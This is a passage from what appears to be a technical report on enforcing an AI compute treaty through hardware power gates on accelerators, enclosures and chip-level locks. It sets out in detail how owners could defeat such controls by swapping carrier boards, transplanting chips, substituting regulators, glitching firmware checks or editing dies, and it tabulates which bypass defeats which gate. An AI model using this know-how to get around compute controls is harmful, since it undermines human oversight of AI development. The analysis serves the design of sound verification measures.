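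Nvidia released the V100 in 2017 as both an ordinary plug-in card and an assembly in a format called SXM2. An SXM2 assembly plugs flat into a carrier board, much like an Open Compute assembly, and includes its own final regulators. The carrier supplies power and connects the chip to neighboring GPUs through NVLink, Nvidia's fast interconnect. As data centers retired their V100s, hobbyists could buy the assemblies cheaply but had no servers to put them in.

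Nvidia keeps the details of its SXM2 socket confidential. Benchoff (2025), in *Reverse Engineering the Nvidia SXM2 Socket*, worked them out alone. He started from an adapter made in China, used a multimeter to find which contacts were connected, and measured the dimensions with digital calipers. The adapter had little on it besides connectors and a fan controller. He then published the design files for anyone to use.

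These adapters work. In *Hacking a Server-Grade NVIDIA GPU Into a Home Desktop*, Bild describes how Oscar Molnar added a V100 to a PC that already had a gaming card. Together, the two cards ran a language model with 27 billion parameters at 32 tokens (word fragments) per second. *AI enthusiast adds Nvidia Tesla V100 as loud as a lawnmower* (Tyson, 2026) puts the cost at $266. The very loud fan and Nvidia's newer drivers, which no longer support the chip, gave Molnar more trouble than power did. Tom's Hardware covered a similar build that cost $200, half of it for the adapter.

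The cheap adapters have no NVLink, so they cut the chip's communication speed by about nine-tenths, though they don't affect its computing speed. According to Nvidia's datasheet, the SXM2 version of the V100 can exchange 300 gigabytes per second with other chips, and the version that uses an ordinary expansion slot can exchange 32.

Hobbyists can buy boards that keep the NVLink connections between GPUs, at a higher price. HardverFokusz.hu's *Négy Tesla V100 GPU-ból épült AI-erőmű* (2026) describes four V100s on one carrier with NVLink at the full 300 gigabytes per second. The builder, Jun Yamog, cooled them with modified heat sinks from A100s. On longer prompts, the four GPUs ran a language model 40 percent faster than a DGX Spark, Nvidia's small desktop AI computer. Tom's Hardware's *Lawyer builds private AI server with eight used Nvidia V100 GPUs* describes a server with two four-GPU boards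 that cost about $2,400 each. One power connector burned during the project. Less than two weeks later, *Lawyer's $9,450 private AI server of 12 used Nvidia V100s now runs* (Downing, 2026) reported that the machine had grown to 12 V100s, at a total cost of less than $800 per accelerator. A public project, pigeon-labs-stack's *v100-sxm2-reference*, is working toward an open-source carrier with NVLink for two or four GPUs.

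A lawyer with an office power supply can therefore run a dozen V100 data-center accelerators on boards that Nvidia did not make, but the V100 is nine years old and draws only 300 watts.

The evidence is weaker for newer chips. *NVIDIA A100 (SXM4 → PCIe) won't POST when both 8-pin PSU cables*, a post on Nvidia's developer forum, describes an A100 converted to fit a PCIe slot. The computer started with one of the two power cables connected but not with both. Such conversions evidently exist for the A100, though this one was unreliable.

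Zuhair's *SXM-To-PCIe Adapter Board Will Let Users Convert NVIDIA's Top H100 AI GPUs* describes an H100 adapter listed on a Chinese marketplace for about $16. Despite the title, Zuhair notes that nobody had tested the adapter, and no public demonstration seems to have followed. Its connectors can supply 525 watts, while Lenovo Press lists the SXM version of the H100 at 700 watts. If the adapter works at all, an owner could cap the chip's power and accept a lower speed. The listing is weak evidence about what hobbyists can do with an H100, and even weaker evidence about what a state could do, since a state could spend a thousand times as much on each board.

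Newer assemblies also need better power delivery and cooling. Lenovo Press lists the B200 at 1,000 watts in its eight-GPU servers, more than three times what a V100 draws. One of those servers uses water cooling.

### Training without the fast links

Losing NVLink matters little to someone running many separate copies of a model that fits on one accelerator. It matters more in training, because the chips have to exchange results constantly.

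An H100's own links carry about 900 gigabytes per second, while an expansion slot of the type on the $16 adapter carries about 64, counting both directions. That is roughly 14 times slower. Suppose a training step normally spends 10 percent of its time on these links, and that computing and communication do not overlap:

relative time per step = 0.9 + (0.1 × 14) = 2.3

At the rate used earlier, 10,000 H100s would then reach the draft treaty's limit of 10^24 FLOP in about 2.7 days instead of 1.2. If communication normally took 30 percent of each step, they would take 5.7 days. Engineers could reduce the slowdown by overlapping communication with computation or dividing the model differently. Training could slow down more for very large models, which have to be spread over many chips.

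Even a severe slowdown would therefore delay an owner with 10,000 chips by only days. The delay would be longer if the owner had few chips or wanted to train something far above the limit. At the same 2.3-fold slowdown, a training run of 10^26 FLOP would take about nine months instead of about four.

### Factories that move chips to new boards

If the gate is on the assembly itself, a new carrier does not bypass it. The owner has to remove the chip from its board and solder it to another. Chinese factories already do this with consumer graphics cards.

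TechPowerUp reported that factories were taking the GPUs and memory chips from RTX 4090 cards and soldering them to Chinese-made boards better suited to servers. The cards had reached China before a US export ban. A later version of the modification doubled the card's memory to 48 gigabytes, and Tom's Hardware followed a Russian technician, VIK-on, who did it by hand. The kit cost about $142 and contained a cooler and a new board with most components already installed. VIK-on moved the GPU and 12 memory chips to the new board and added 12 more memory chips. With the extra chips at $24 each, the whole upgrade would cost $430.

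An owner who only wanted to remove a gate would not need the extra memory, so the relevant price is closer to $142, about 9 percent of the card's $1,599 launch price, plus labor and losses. VIK-on also had to install leaked, modified firmware. The firmware checks an identity number in the GPU at start-up, so a transplant can require software work as well as soldering.

The automated factories mentioned earlier do the same with the RTX 5090. Wccftech estimates from a video that one of them has "probably" converted thousands of cards. The factory tests each GPU before removing it, and TechRadar reports that inspection systems check the alignment of the parts on the new board. Another Wccftech report describes a company that had deployed nearly a thousand RTX 4090s and 5090s, with no melted power connectors on the 5090s. These figures come from videos and from companies with a commercial interest,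 but together they are strong evidence that factories can move chips in the thousands.

An accelerator's memory is stacked in the same package as the processor, while a consumer card's memory consists of separate chips around the GPU. This makes the owner's work easier, since there is one part to move instead of 13, but the package is larger and much more expensive, and the heat needed to unsolder it can warp it or damage the memory. The new board also has to carry more current and, for efficient training, provide the fast links that a gaming card lacks.

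There is some evidence that a data-center chip, NVIDIA's V100, has been transplanted onto new boards. AI-Radar's *New Custom V100 GPUs for On-Premise Deployments* describes a Chinese video that shows V100s on boards half the usual height, with NVLink. They were available only by pre-order at the time. According to a Reddit post relayed in PulseAugur's *Chinese hackers reverse-engineer NVIDIA Tesla V100 GPU, offer cheaper replica*, the work took a year and required identifying 2,963 connections under the chip. Prices started at about $220. The word "replica" in the title is misleading because the post describes a new board for the V100, not a copy of the chip itself.

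A video and a Reddit post are weak evidence, but if they are accurate, a small group has already moved a chip with stacked memory to a board the group designed and kept the fast links working. An owner could do the same year of work before breaking the agreement.

The share of chips that die during a transplant matters more to the owner of H100s than the price of the boards, and no factory appears to have published it. Suppose a new board costs $2,000, including assembly, and 5 percent of the chips die:

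cost for 10,000 H100s = 10,000 × ($2,000 + 0.05 × $31,000) = $35.5 million

The cost is about 11 percent of the chips' value, similar to the rewiring costs estimated from Chinese repair prices. If half the chips failed, the cost would rise to $175 million and the owner would have only 5,000 left. A factory could practice on broken accelerators first, so losses would probably be well below half unless something in the package made removal dangerous.

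### Rebuilding a tray or a rack

Nvidia's rack systems look much harder to replace. In one rack, copper cables and nine trays of switches connect 72 GPUs into one group (Nvidia, 2025). A Rubin GPU's links carry 3.6 terabytes per second (Gigabyte, 2026), 12 times the V100's figure. The research firm SemiAnalysis lists the parts of a Vera Rubin rack, which include special board materials, high-speed connectors, switch chips, cold plates and several stages of power conversion. Copying all of this would be a huge project even for a state.

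The owner already has the rack and can keep using whatever the gate does not control. If the gate is on the rack's feed, the owner can bypass it by powering the trays from another 50-volt source. Five thousand Vera Rubin compute boards, which hold 10,000 GPUs, draw about 24 megawatts. The data center already has that much power, so the owner only has to buy converters and cable.

If the gate is on the compute board, the owner has to replace that board and move two GPUs, a general-purpose processor and their memory to the new one. The switch trays, cables and cooling can stay. The new board has to fit the existing connectors and carry signals at full speed, which requires a very good board factory and probably several failed prototypes. There is no public evidence that anyone outside Nvidia's suppliers has built one.

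A state with a large electronics industry has advantages that repair shops and hobbyists lack. It can order chip packagers, board makers and power engineers to work together. It might get the original design files from a manufacturer in its territory, which would save the year otherwise spent tracing connections. A run of 5,000 boards is also small for an industry that makes phones and computers by the million. The hardest components to replace may be Nvidia's switch chips, which connect the accelerators on many recent carrier boards, but the owner can take those from the old boards.

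If a treaty counts only accelerators, an owner could also prepare by stockpiling thousands of empty carrier boards without declaring them. The parties could require owners to declare carriers, compute boards and switch chips as well. Inspectors would then have a reason to ask why a data center with 1,250 carriers had bought 2,500. A state that made the boards in its own factories would be harder to catch.

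### Which gates each substitute defeats

Moving the accelerator assembly to a different carrier board bypasses a power gate on the original carrier. Nothing ties the assembly to that carrier, so any compatible board can provide the power, data connections and start-up signals it needs. The verification module stays on the original carrier, where it correctly measures no current.

With spare carriers ready, this would also be fast. If 100 technicians could each move the assemblies from four carriers a day, at eight assemblies per carrier, they would move 3,200 accelerators a day and finish all 10,000 in a little over three days. If the new carriers kept the fast links and each chip started work as soon as it was moved, the owner would reach 10^24 FLOP after 2.7 days, before the technicians had finished. Hiding the enable wire deep inside the old carrier would not prevent this, because the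 accelerators would no longer be on that carrier.

| Where the gate is | New supply at 50 V | Different carrier board | External final regulator | New board for the chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rack feed | Defeats it | Defeats it, with a new supply | Not by itself, because the other rails stay off | Defeats it, with a new supply |
| Input switch on the carrier | Defeats it if connected after the switch | Defeats it | Not by itself | Defeats it |
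| Enable or reset signal from the carrier | No effect | Defeats it | Replaces the main rail but not the reset signal | Defeats it |
| Enable signal on the assembly | No effect | No effect | Defeats it for the main rail | Defeats it |
| Final regulator that checks for a key | No effect | No effect | Defeats it | Defeats it |
| Inside the chip's package | No effect | No effect | No effect | No effect |

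Many Vera Rubin gates would fall in the middle of this table. The compute board holds both the input switch and the GPUs, so the owner cannot unplug the chips and leave the gate behind. The owner has to solder near the gate or move the chips, which makes the compute board a better place for a gate than an Open Compute carrier.

The closer a gate is to the chip, the slower and riskier it is for the owner to bypass. The work ranges from plugging in a new supply to unsoldering a package worth tens of thousands of dollars. But moving the package to a new board bypasses every gate outside the package, even a regulator with perfect cryptography. To prevent this, the chip would have to reject any regulator it wasn't paired with, or an enclosure would have to stop the owner from removing the chip in working order.

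## Tying the power supply to the chip

An owner can get around a power gate by faking the enable signal, wiring around the switch, substituting another regulator or moving the chip to a new board. These methods all work because the chip runs on any supply with the right voltage, enough current and a few simple start-up signals. A gate outside the package can therefore block only the supply it is attached to, and the owner can connect another.

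To prevent that, something inside the package has to check for permission. The chip could check the identity of its regulator or of the verification module. Its designer could also move the final regulator into the package, or lock power switches on the silicon. All of these options need the chipmaker's help and shift control from the module to the chip.

### Pairing

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* suggests pairing components as a defense against the factories that move gaming chips to new boards. The paired components would compare identifiers before they work together, and would stop working if someone had recombined them.

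A fixed identification number would not be enough, because the owner could read it from the original regulator and copy it into a substitute. In a stronger version, the chip would check the regulator using a secret key and fresh random numbers, as in the authenticated commands described earlier, and would stay in reset unless the regulator answered correctly.

The extra circuitry can be small. Engineers have designed similar checks for chiplets, the separate pieces of silicon that share a package in many modern processors. *AuthenTree* (2025) describes a scheme for detecting substituted chiplets that runs in less than a microsecond and occupies as little as 0.48 percent of the chip's area. *SAFE-SiP* (Tashdid and Farheen, 2025) describes another that occupies about 3 percent on average. Both schemes protect a supply chain whose companies distrust each other, which is an easier problem than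 stopping an owner who has thousands of finished packages to experiment on.

Pairing the chip with its regulator has a basic flaw, because a correct answer proves only that the original regulator is connected, not that it is supplying the current. The owner could leave it in place to answer the chip while another regulator delivers the 875 amperes. An owner moving the chip to a new board could bring the old regulator's controller along, so the pairing would add just one more part to move.

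Pairing with the module works better if the chip requires a fresh signed message at regular intervals and the module sends one only while it has consent. The owner then gains nothing by leaving the module connected. But the chip, rather than an external switch, now enforces the lease. The module can still use such a switch, for example to cut power before the lease expires, but the owner can bypass the switch as before.

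Of these changes, only this one might reach many deployed chips, because the check could run in firmware. Petrie and Aarne note that Nvidia's GPUs reportedly contain 10 to 40 small general-purpose cores, including one with access to everything in the GPU. The chipmaker would have to write and sign the update, and the chip would have to reject older firmware so that the owner couldn't reinstall a version from before the treaty.

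Firmware is also the easiest of these locks to break. According to Petrie and Aarne, the most common physical attack on signed firmware disturbs the chip's voltage while the chip checks the signature, and an owner who has replaced the regulator controls that voltage. They also consider a design in which the chip needs a protected copy of its firmware to run. One rogue employee of the manufacturer could leak a usable copy, and the owner could then use it to unlock every device.

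### A regulator inside the package

The faster a regulator switches, the smaller its coils and capacitors can be. If it switches fast enough, they fit inside the processor's package. Engineers call this design an integrated voltage regulator.

Intel has mass-produced integrated voltage regulators since the early 2010s. Radhakrishnan, Javvaji and Butzen (2026), in *Driving Power Delivery Innovations for the AI Data Center Era*, explain that Intel's first version had its switches and controller on the processor die and its coils in the package. Later Xeon server processors used smaller coils with magnetic cores. Intel's newest design is a separate chiplet that uses capacitors instead of coils to lower an input of up to 2.4 volts to the voltage the processor needs, with an efficiency above 90 percent. It still works when ground to less than a tenth of a millimeter thick, so it can fit directly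 under the processor die.

Chipmakers want these regulators in AI accelerators for reasons unrelated to treaties. Radhakrishnan and colleagues estimate that with the regulator on the board, resistance wastes 89 watts in delivering power to a 1,000-watt GPU and 2,222 watts in delivering it to a 5,000-watt GPU. *Implementing Vertical Power Delivery for AI Processors*, by Roth, Ranucci and Chen, calls integrated regulators a "must have" for future AI processors. Roth and Ranucci work at TSMC, which manufactures most leading AI chips.

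Several suppliers have announced products:

- Marvell (2025) offers integrated regulators from six partner companies to customers for whom it designs AI chips.
- Ferric, one of those partners, launched a regulator in August 2025 that delivers 160 amperes from 35.5 square millimeters of silicon, according to I-Connect007 (2025). Six of them could supply a 700-watt accelerator.
- Navitas, a maker of power chips, bought Claros, which is developing regulators for mounting in or embedding in a processor's package. Semiconductor Today's *Navitas completes acquisition of Claros* reported the purchase in October 2026.
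- PowerLattice, a startup, had raised $86 million by the end of October 2026. Nexithon Technologies' *PowerLattice's $86M Bet* (2026) notes that it has named no customer and gave its demonstration on a device that imitates a processor's load.

None of these announcements names an AI accelerator already on sale with such a regulator. Radhakrishnan and colleagues expect Intel's packaged regulators in the late 2020s.

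Moving the regulator into the package does not create a gate by itself. The integrated regulator still needs a supply from the board, and it accepts any supply of the right voltage. It also makes the owner's work easier, because the package now takes a higher voltage and less current. Using the efficiencies that Roth and colleagues estimate, a chip that needs 700 watts at 0.7 volts would draw:

| Voltage entering the package | Efficiency of the integrated regulator | Current entering the package |
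|---|---|---|
| 0.7 V | No integrated regulator | 1,000 A |
| 1.4 V | 85% | 588 A |
| 2.8 V | 80% | 313 A |
| 5.6 V | 70% | 179 A |

At 1.4 volts, one of the $250 overclocking boards described earlier would be just enough to power the chip, which would otherwise need two. The integrated regulator also handles much of any sudden change in power demand, so the owner's supply could probably be farther from the chip and respond more slowly.

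To act as a gate, the integrated regulator would have to stay off until it received a valid lease. The package would also need to have no external contact connected directly to the low-voltage rail, because the owner could use one to power the chip without the regulator. If both conditions were met, the owner could not bypass the gate by replacing the board. They would have to open each package and alter it without damaging the processor or the stacked memory.

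How hard the regulator is for an owner to reach depends on where it sits. Radhakrishnan and colleagues describe placing it on the underside of the package as a practical first step, but an owner can reach it there by unsoldering the package. A regulator embedded beneath the die is much better protected, since the owner would probably have to lift off the die to reach it.

The chip designer, the regulator supplier and the packaging company would all have to cooperate, and nobody could add such a regulator to a finished package. Marvell and Intel promote integrated regulators for their efficiency and speed, so a treaty would have to fund or require the key check. The module would deliver leases to the regulator. If the owner destroyed the module, the chip would lose power when the last lease ran out.

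### Power switches on the silicon

Many processors can already cut power to parts of themselves. *ReGate* (Xue and Huang, 2025) describes the usual method, which places a transistor between a block of circuits and either its supply or ground. Turning off the transistor stops the small current that leaks through the block even when it is idle.

AI chips modeled on Google's TPU mostly lack these switches. Xue and Huang calculate that 30 to 72 percent of the energy such chips use while busy goes to leakage and other constant losses. Their design adds switches to each major part of the chip. In simulations, it cut energy use by an average of 15.5 percent and slowed the work by less than half a percent. The added circuits take up less than 3.3 percent of the chip. A chipmaker could therefore have a commercial reason to include the switches, and a treaty would only have to change what controls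 them.

For a power gate, the switches would start off, and a circuit on the die would turn them on after checking a lease. Xue and Huang's design would have to change because it lets software force a part of the chip on. This is sensible for saving energy, but it would let the owner's software override the gate.

Chips that check licenses already exist. Intel On Demand, which *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms* cites as a precedent, requires customers to buy a license to unlock certain functions of a processor they already have. According to *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, AI chipmakers would probably include licensing for computation only if a regulation or treaty required it.

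The owner could not get around a switch on the die by replacing the regulator, board or package. They would have to alter the silicon or make the checking circuit fail. But if one circuit checks the lease and one wire carries the result to every switch, a single successful alteration would let the whole chip run without a valid lease. This is the same weakness the enable signal has, but exploiting it at a microscopic scale takes far better equipment.

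Adding switches to a chip requires new silicon. If a deployed chip already has switches controlled by firmware, the chipmaker might be able to add a lease check with an update, but that check would be open to the same attacks as any other firmware.

### Thousands of locks on one chip

Petrie's 2025 off-switch removes the single weak point by repeating the license check in thousands of separate security blocks. Each block can control logic as simple as routing data left or right, as long as calculations go wrong without that logic.

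A block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, nearly all of them for checking the signature. An H100 has 80 billion, so:

share of the chip = 10,000 blocks × 40,000 transistors ÷ 80 billion = 0.5 percent

Petrie derives these figures from published circuit sizes, not from a working chip.

The blocks gate logic rather than power, so a power meter could not confirm that the chip is off, just as it could not with a gate on the reset line. The advantage is that the source of the power does not matter.

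An owner would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the logic beside them. The usual tool for editing a finished chip is a focused ion beam, which cuts and deposits material at microscopic scale. Petrie notes that the circuits in chips made below 7 nanometers are finer than most common versions of the tool can resolve. Suppose an owner had a better one, needed 5,000 edits per chip at ten minutes each, and ruined the chip only once in a thousand edits:

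- machine time per chip = 5,000 × 10 minutes = about 35 days
- share of chips that survive = 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰ = 0.7 percent

Of 10,000 chips, about 67 would still work. No countermeasure on a circuit board comes close to this.

Repeating the block does not protect against a flaw that every copy shares. If the signature check had an error, or someone stole the signing key, every block would open at once. The matching public key is part of the chip's wiring, so nobody could replace it afterward. Petrie recommends requiring several parties to sign, using different keys for different batches of chips, and mixing several block designs. One alternative design uses no cryptography and instead stores 10,000 secret bits in each block. Even after five years of monthly licenses had revealed half of those bits, guessing a valid license would take about a year.

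The main adversary Petrie considers is a secret non-state project with a budget of about $1 billion. He calls a state that openly attacks its own chips the "ambitious" case, and this case matters most for a treaty.

With 10,000 blocks per chip, the parties would also have to sign 100 million licenses each time they renewed consent for 10,000 chips. Computers can sign that many, but an owner who wants to check what leaves an isolated data center would have to review about 1.6 gigabytes of random numbers, where secrets would be easy to hide.

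| Method | Who has to cooperate | Can deployed chips be changed? | What the owner has to alter | What the module still does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairing with the module | Chipmaker and the module's makers | Perhaps, through firmware | Firmware, or the circuit that checks it | Signs messages to the chip |
| Integrated regulator that checks leases | Chip designer, regulator supplier, packaging company | No | The inside of each package | Delivers leases |
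| Locked switches on the die | Chipmaker | Only if firmware controls existing switches | A few points on each die | Delivers leases |
| Petrie's security blocks | Chipmaker | No | Thousands of points on each die | Delivers licenses, if anything |

In the last three rows, the parties could send their signed permission straight to the chip and use the module only to gather evidence of what the chip is doing.

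### Trusting the chip again

An external module was attractive because rival states would not have to trust each other's chips. A lock inside the chip removes that advantage. Nvidia's objection to permanent kill switches also applies fully to such a lock, but only partly to an external module.

Each party would have to audit the chip or trust its maker. Petrie suggests examining the final design and taking apart a random sample of finished chips to photograph their circuits. If a maker had secretly left working locks out of 1 percent of its chips, inspectors who examined 300 would miss the fraud about 5 percent of the time, and would destroy $9.3 million worth of H100s. The maker would also need a second set of manufacturing masks to produce the altered chips, since the lock is part of the same pattern as the rest of the chip. But sampling is much weaker against a hidden flaw that every chip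 shares, because the inspectors have to recognize the flaw.

Petrie and Aarne point out that security hardware spread throughout an accelerator is harder to disable but also harder for outsiders to audit. They suggest confining the security functions to dedicated blocks with a published design. Each side could then check the blocks, but not whether the chip has a path around them. Petrie lists using such a path as a separate attack, in which the owner runs a workload that uses only unguarded circuits. Auditors would need the layout of the whole chip to rule this out, and its designer keeps that layout as a trade secret.

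The audit matters most when the maker and the owner are on the same side. If China owns locked chips that an American company designed, the United States can be fairly confident that the locks work, but China would worry that they do more than the treaty allows. If China designs and makes the chips it owns, the United States has to rely on locks that Chinese industry built and might know how to open. China has the same problem with American chips owned by Americans.

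## What an enclosure would have to surround

Locks inside the chip would require rival states to trust each other's chips. The alternative is to leave the chip as it is and put it in an enclosure. This could work on existing hardware, but only if the enclosure also keeps the owner from reaching the wires, regulators and connectors that the bypasses depend on.

### The boundary rule

Every bypass described so far reaches the circuit between the power gate and the accelerator chip. The enclosure therefore has to contain the gate, the final regulator, every conductor after the gate, and the accelerator with its memory. It also has to contain whatever receives the module's permission and acts on it.

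If the parties seal only the module in a box that nobody can open, and run a wire from it to the regulator's enable input, the owner can still run the chip without damaging the box. The owner can apply 3.3 volts to the regulator's end of the wire or plug the accelerator assembly into a different carrier board.

Sealing only the regulator fails, even if it rejects any command without the right key. The owner can connect a second regulator to the copper between the enclosure and the chip, as overclockers already do with graphics cards. Sealing the regulator and the chip together but leaving the gate outside also fails, because any 54-volt supply will run them.

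If the module is outside the enclosure, it has to send its permission in as a signed lease, because the owner could imitate a plain "on" voltage at the wall. A small receiver inside checks the signature, tracks the time and holds the gate on. If the whole module is inside, an ordinary wire can connect it to the gate.

Conductors that lead out of the enclosure are as dangerous as those that lead in. For example, if the 12-volt supply behind the gate also runs a fan outside the enclosure, the owner could feed current back through the fan's wires. Equipment outside therefore needs a separate supply. An Open Compute assembly also takes smaller supplies besides its main one. These need a gate too, or a design that keeps them from powering the chip's main logic.

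*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* proposes almost the same enclosure for a different purpose. It puts the chip, all of its memory and the guarantee processor in one enclosure so that the processor can monitor everything that goes in and out. A power gate doesn't need to monitor data, but the enclosure would still have to include the accelerator's memory, because the memory is in the same package as the chip.

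### Where power and data should enter

The wall should cross the power supply where the voltage is high, so that the current is low. A 700-watt accelerator takes about 13 amperes at 54 volts, which an ordinary household cord can carry. A wall between the final regulator and the chip would have to let about 875 amperes through without disturbing the chip's voltage. This rules out enclosing only an ordinary package, because the regulator and the gate would both be outside the wall. The package would need an integrated regulator, and even then its supply current would be well over 100 amperes.

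The same principle applies to a rack. NVIDIA's *Hardware*, a guide to its GB200 rack, puts the rack's consumption at about 120 kilowatts. If the power supply units were outside the wall, about 2,400 amperes would have to cross it at 50 volts. If they were inside, a three-phase, 480-volt feed would bring in the same power at about 144 amperes per conductor.

Data is easier to pass through a wall around a rack than through one around a single tray. According to *Characterizing the Scalability and Performance of Large-Scale AI Training Under Multi-Tenancy* (2026), each GPU in Nvidia's GB300 rack can exchange 1.8 terabytes per second with the others, and this traffic, up to 130 terabytes per second in total, stays inside the rack. The GB200 rack has the same layout, and each of its 18 compute trays has four network ports of 400 gigabits per second for traffic to other racks. Those 72 ports together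 carry at most 7.2 terabytes per second, counting both directions, which is about one-eighteenth of the traffic inside the rack. Optical fiber suits these ports because the owner cannot send useful amounts of electric power through glass.

A wall around a single tray would have to let through all the traffic between its four GPUs and the switch trays. Extra connectors weaken these fast signals, so the tray's existing connectors would probably have to form part of the wall.

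### Getting the heat out

Nearly all the power that enters an enclosure has to leave as heat. Petrie and Aarne consider putting the wall either between the chip and its cooler or around both.

A wall between the chip and its cooler has to conduct heat extremely well. If 1,200 watts pass through 30 square centimeters, five millimeters of copper would make the chip about 5 degrees Celsius hotter. A layer of ordinary plastic only a tenth of a millimeter thick, such as a film carrying sensor wires, would make it about 160 degrees hotter, which would destroy the chip.

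If the cooler is inside, air or liquid has to carry the heat through the wall. To remove 1,200 watts while warming by 10 degrees, air has to flow at about 100 liters per second. If the air moves at 5 meters per second, the enclosure would need an inlet and an outlet of about 200 square centimeters each, large enough for a hand to fit through. Petrie and Aarne suggest filling such openings with metal-coated foam, which lets air through but leaves no straight path for a tool. Water could remove the same heat at 1.7 liters per minute, through pipes about 5 millimeters wide.

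A sealed loop would avoid even those small holes. Coolant would circulate inside the enclosure and pass its heat to the building's water through a heat exchanger in the wall. But the pump would also be inside, where it would be hard to replace.

Many trays need two kinds of cooling. NVIDIA's *Understanding Your Grace-Blackwell Systems* describes trays in which liquid cools the processors and the main network chips, and air cools everything else. A sealed tray would need either air openings or a small radiator and fans inside.

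Heat exchangers large enough for a rack already exist, so the cooling technology itself is not the obstacle. Supermicro's *NVIDIA GB200 NVL72 SuperCluster* (2025) lists a 250-kilowatt coolant unit, as well as 180- and 240-kilowatt units that release the heat into the air and need no water from the building. None of these is part of a tamper-resistant wall.

### From one package to a whole hall

Petrie and Aarne expect larger enclosures to be quicker to design and install because they don't have to fit closely around particular hardware. Using the standard dimensions of a server tray or rack would make this quicker still. In their extreme case, the data center itself is the enclosure.

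| Enclosure around | Cooling | Data crossing the wall | Time to deploy | Repair | Accelerators freed by one breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Package | Through the lid | All of the chip's links | Longest, needs new packages | Replace the package | 1 |
| Accelerator assembly | Liquid through the wall, or large air openings | All of the chip's links | Long, one design per type | Replace the assembly | 1 |
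| Server tray | Liquid, plus air or an internal radiator | Links to the switch trays, and the network | Shorter, with standard sizes | Replace the tray, or open it under supervision | 4 in a GB200 tray, 8 in many others |
| Rack | Building water through a heat exchanger | Network only | Shorter still | Spare chips, and supervised opening | 72 |
| Hall | Existing cooling plant | Outside network only | Shortest | Technicians work inside under observation | Thousands |

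With larger enclosures, the owner has fewer walls to break, just as the owner has fewer gates to bypass when each gate controls a whole rack. A larger wall also has more surface where the owner could find a weak spot.

A hall nominally satisfies the boundary rule, but the owner's technicians work inside it, so cameras and inspectors are the only means of detecting a bypass. An owner who expels the inspectors can start rewiring the same day.

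At the other extreme, an enclosure for one assembly is hard to add to existing hardware. The gate is not on the assembly, so the enclosure would need an adapter that carries every fast link between the assembly and the carrier board. Enclosing the whole carrier with its eight assemblies avoids this problem and also stops the owner from moving an assembly to another carrier.

An enclosure of two to eight accelerators, around a compute board or a carrier, therefore looks like the best compromise if a treaty's parties have time to prepare. Enclosing whole racks is more practical when time is short. Petrie and Aarne propose a project to develop a tamper-evident enclosure that could be ready within one to three years, and estimate that adapting existing methods would take 2 to 10 person-years. Preventing tampering is harder than revealing it, and Baker and colleagues list tamper-proof server enclosures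 among the problems that still need research.

### How long a sealed enclosure can go without repair

Data centers are designed so that technicians can open the machines. NVIDIA's *DGX GB200 Service Manual* gives instructions for replacing the system's components. RDP, a hardware vendor, describes swapping a tray as routine, since its coolant fittings disconnect without draining the loop. An enclosure that must stay shut would prevent such repairs, and the more accelerators it holds, the sooner one of them is likely to fail.

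If accelerators fail independently and at a constant rate:

chance of a year without a failure = (1 − yearly failure rate)^number of accelerators

Assuming each accelerator independently has a 5 percent chance of failing in a given year, a sealed rack of 72 has about a 2.5 percent chance (0.95⁷²) of going a year without a failure. On average, 3.6 accelerators would fail each year.

No published figure directly gives the rate at which GPUs are replaced. The best-known data come from Meta's Llama 3 training run, in which faulty GPUs caused 148 of the 419 unexpected interruptions and faulty GPU memory caused 72. Tom's Hardware's *Datacenter GPU service life can be surprisingly short* converts these into a failure rate of about 9 percent a year. But that rate is based on interruptions rather than replacements, and many faulty GPUs work again after a restart.

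The share of failures that a restart can resolve varies widely. *Leto* (2026) reports that restarting on the same hardware resolved 22.7 percent of failures in 19 large training jobs at ByteDance, but cites another study, with 256 GPUs, in which it resolved 73 percent. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) counts 17 failures among 504 B200 GPUs over 55 days, or about 22 per 100 GPUs a year. Ten of them produced a GPU error code, and Nvidia's prescribed remedy for all ten is a reset, a reboot or a restart. A module could allow any of these without anyone opening the enclosure.

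*Terrestrial GPU Annual Failure Rate*, an unsigned review, estimates that 2.5 to 6 percent of GPUs need physical replacement each year, with 4 percent as the central value. It notes that these figures had to be inferred from interruptions, spare capacity and similar evidence. The review was written to help plan data centers in orbit, where repairs are even harder than in a sealed rack.

| Yearly failure rate | 1 accelerator | Tray of 4 | Carrier of 8 | Rack of 72 |
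|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% (low estimate) | 97.5% | 90% | 82% | 16% |
| 4% (central estimate) | 96% | 85% | 72% | 5.3% |
| 5% (assumed above) | 95% | 81% | 66% | 2.5% |
| 6% (high estimate) | 94% | 78% | 61% | 1.2% |
| 9% (every GPU and memory interruption) | 91% | 69% | 47% | 0.1% |

The percentages are the chance that every accelerator in the enclosure survives the year. Even at the lowest failure rate, five racks in six would have a failure within a year. The uncertainty about the rate matters more for a carrier of eight accelerators, which might go unopened for one year or for several.

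Real failures are less evenly spread than the formula assumes. Three of the 63 servers that Lablup studied accounted for more than half of the times operators excluded a server from a job. Testing the hardware before sealing could remove many of the bad units. A 90-day Microsoft evaluation of new A100 servers, cited in the review of failure rates, found defects in about 10 percent of them. New types of accelerator also have early problems. In *Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (2026), Meta reports that the training-failure rate of its AMD MI350X accelerators has more than halved from its peak. The parties might therefore run new machines for a few months, with inspectors present, before sealing them.

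Parts other than accelerators also fail. In a Meta training job on about 32,000 GPUs, storage drives caused 4.4 percent of interruptions, and network switches and cables caused 5.3 percent (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, 2026). *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites hardware failure rates of 2 to 5 percent a month in IBM's AI clusters, with many failures needing repair by the vendor. If that rate applies to each server, a sealed server would have a 54 to 78 percent chance of running for a year without a hardware failure.

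Some of these faults are easy to fix for anyone who can reach the part. *From ASIC to Fleet* (2026) reports that unplugging a network card and plugging it back in fixed the problem in 63 percent of attempts for one large operator's own card and 39 percent for another vendor's.

The boundary rule does not require drives, network cards or fans to be inside the enclosure, so the designers should leave them out wherever they can. A GB200 tray holds five drives and six network cards as well as its four GPUs. Enclosing only the compute boards would let technicians service the other parts freely, which they could not do if the enclosure surrounded the whole rack.

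### Spare chips and supervised opening

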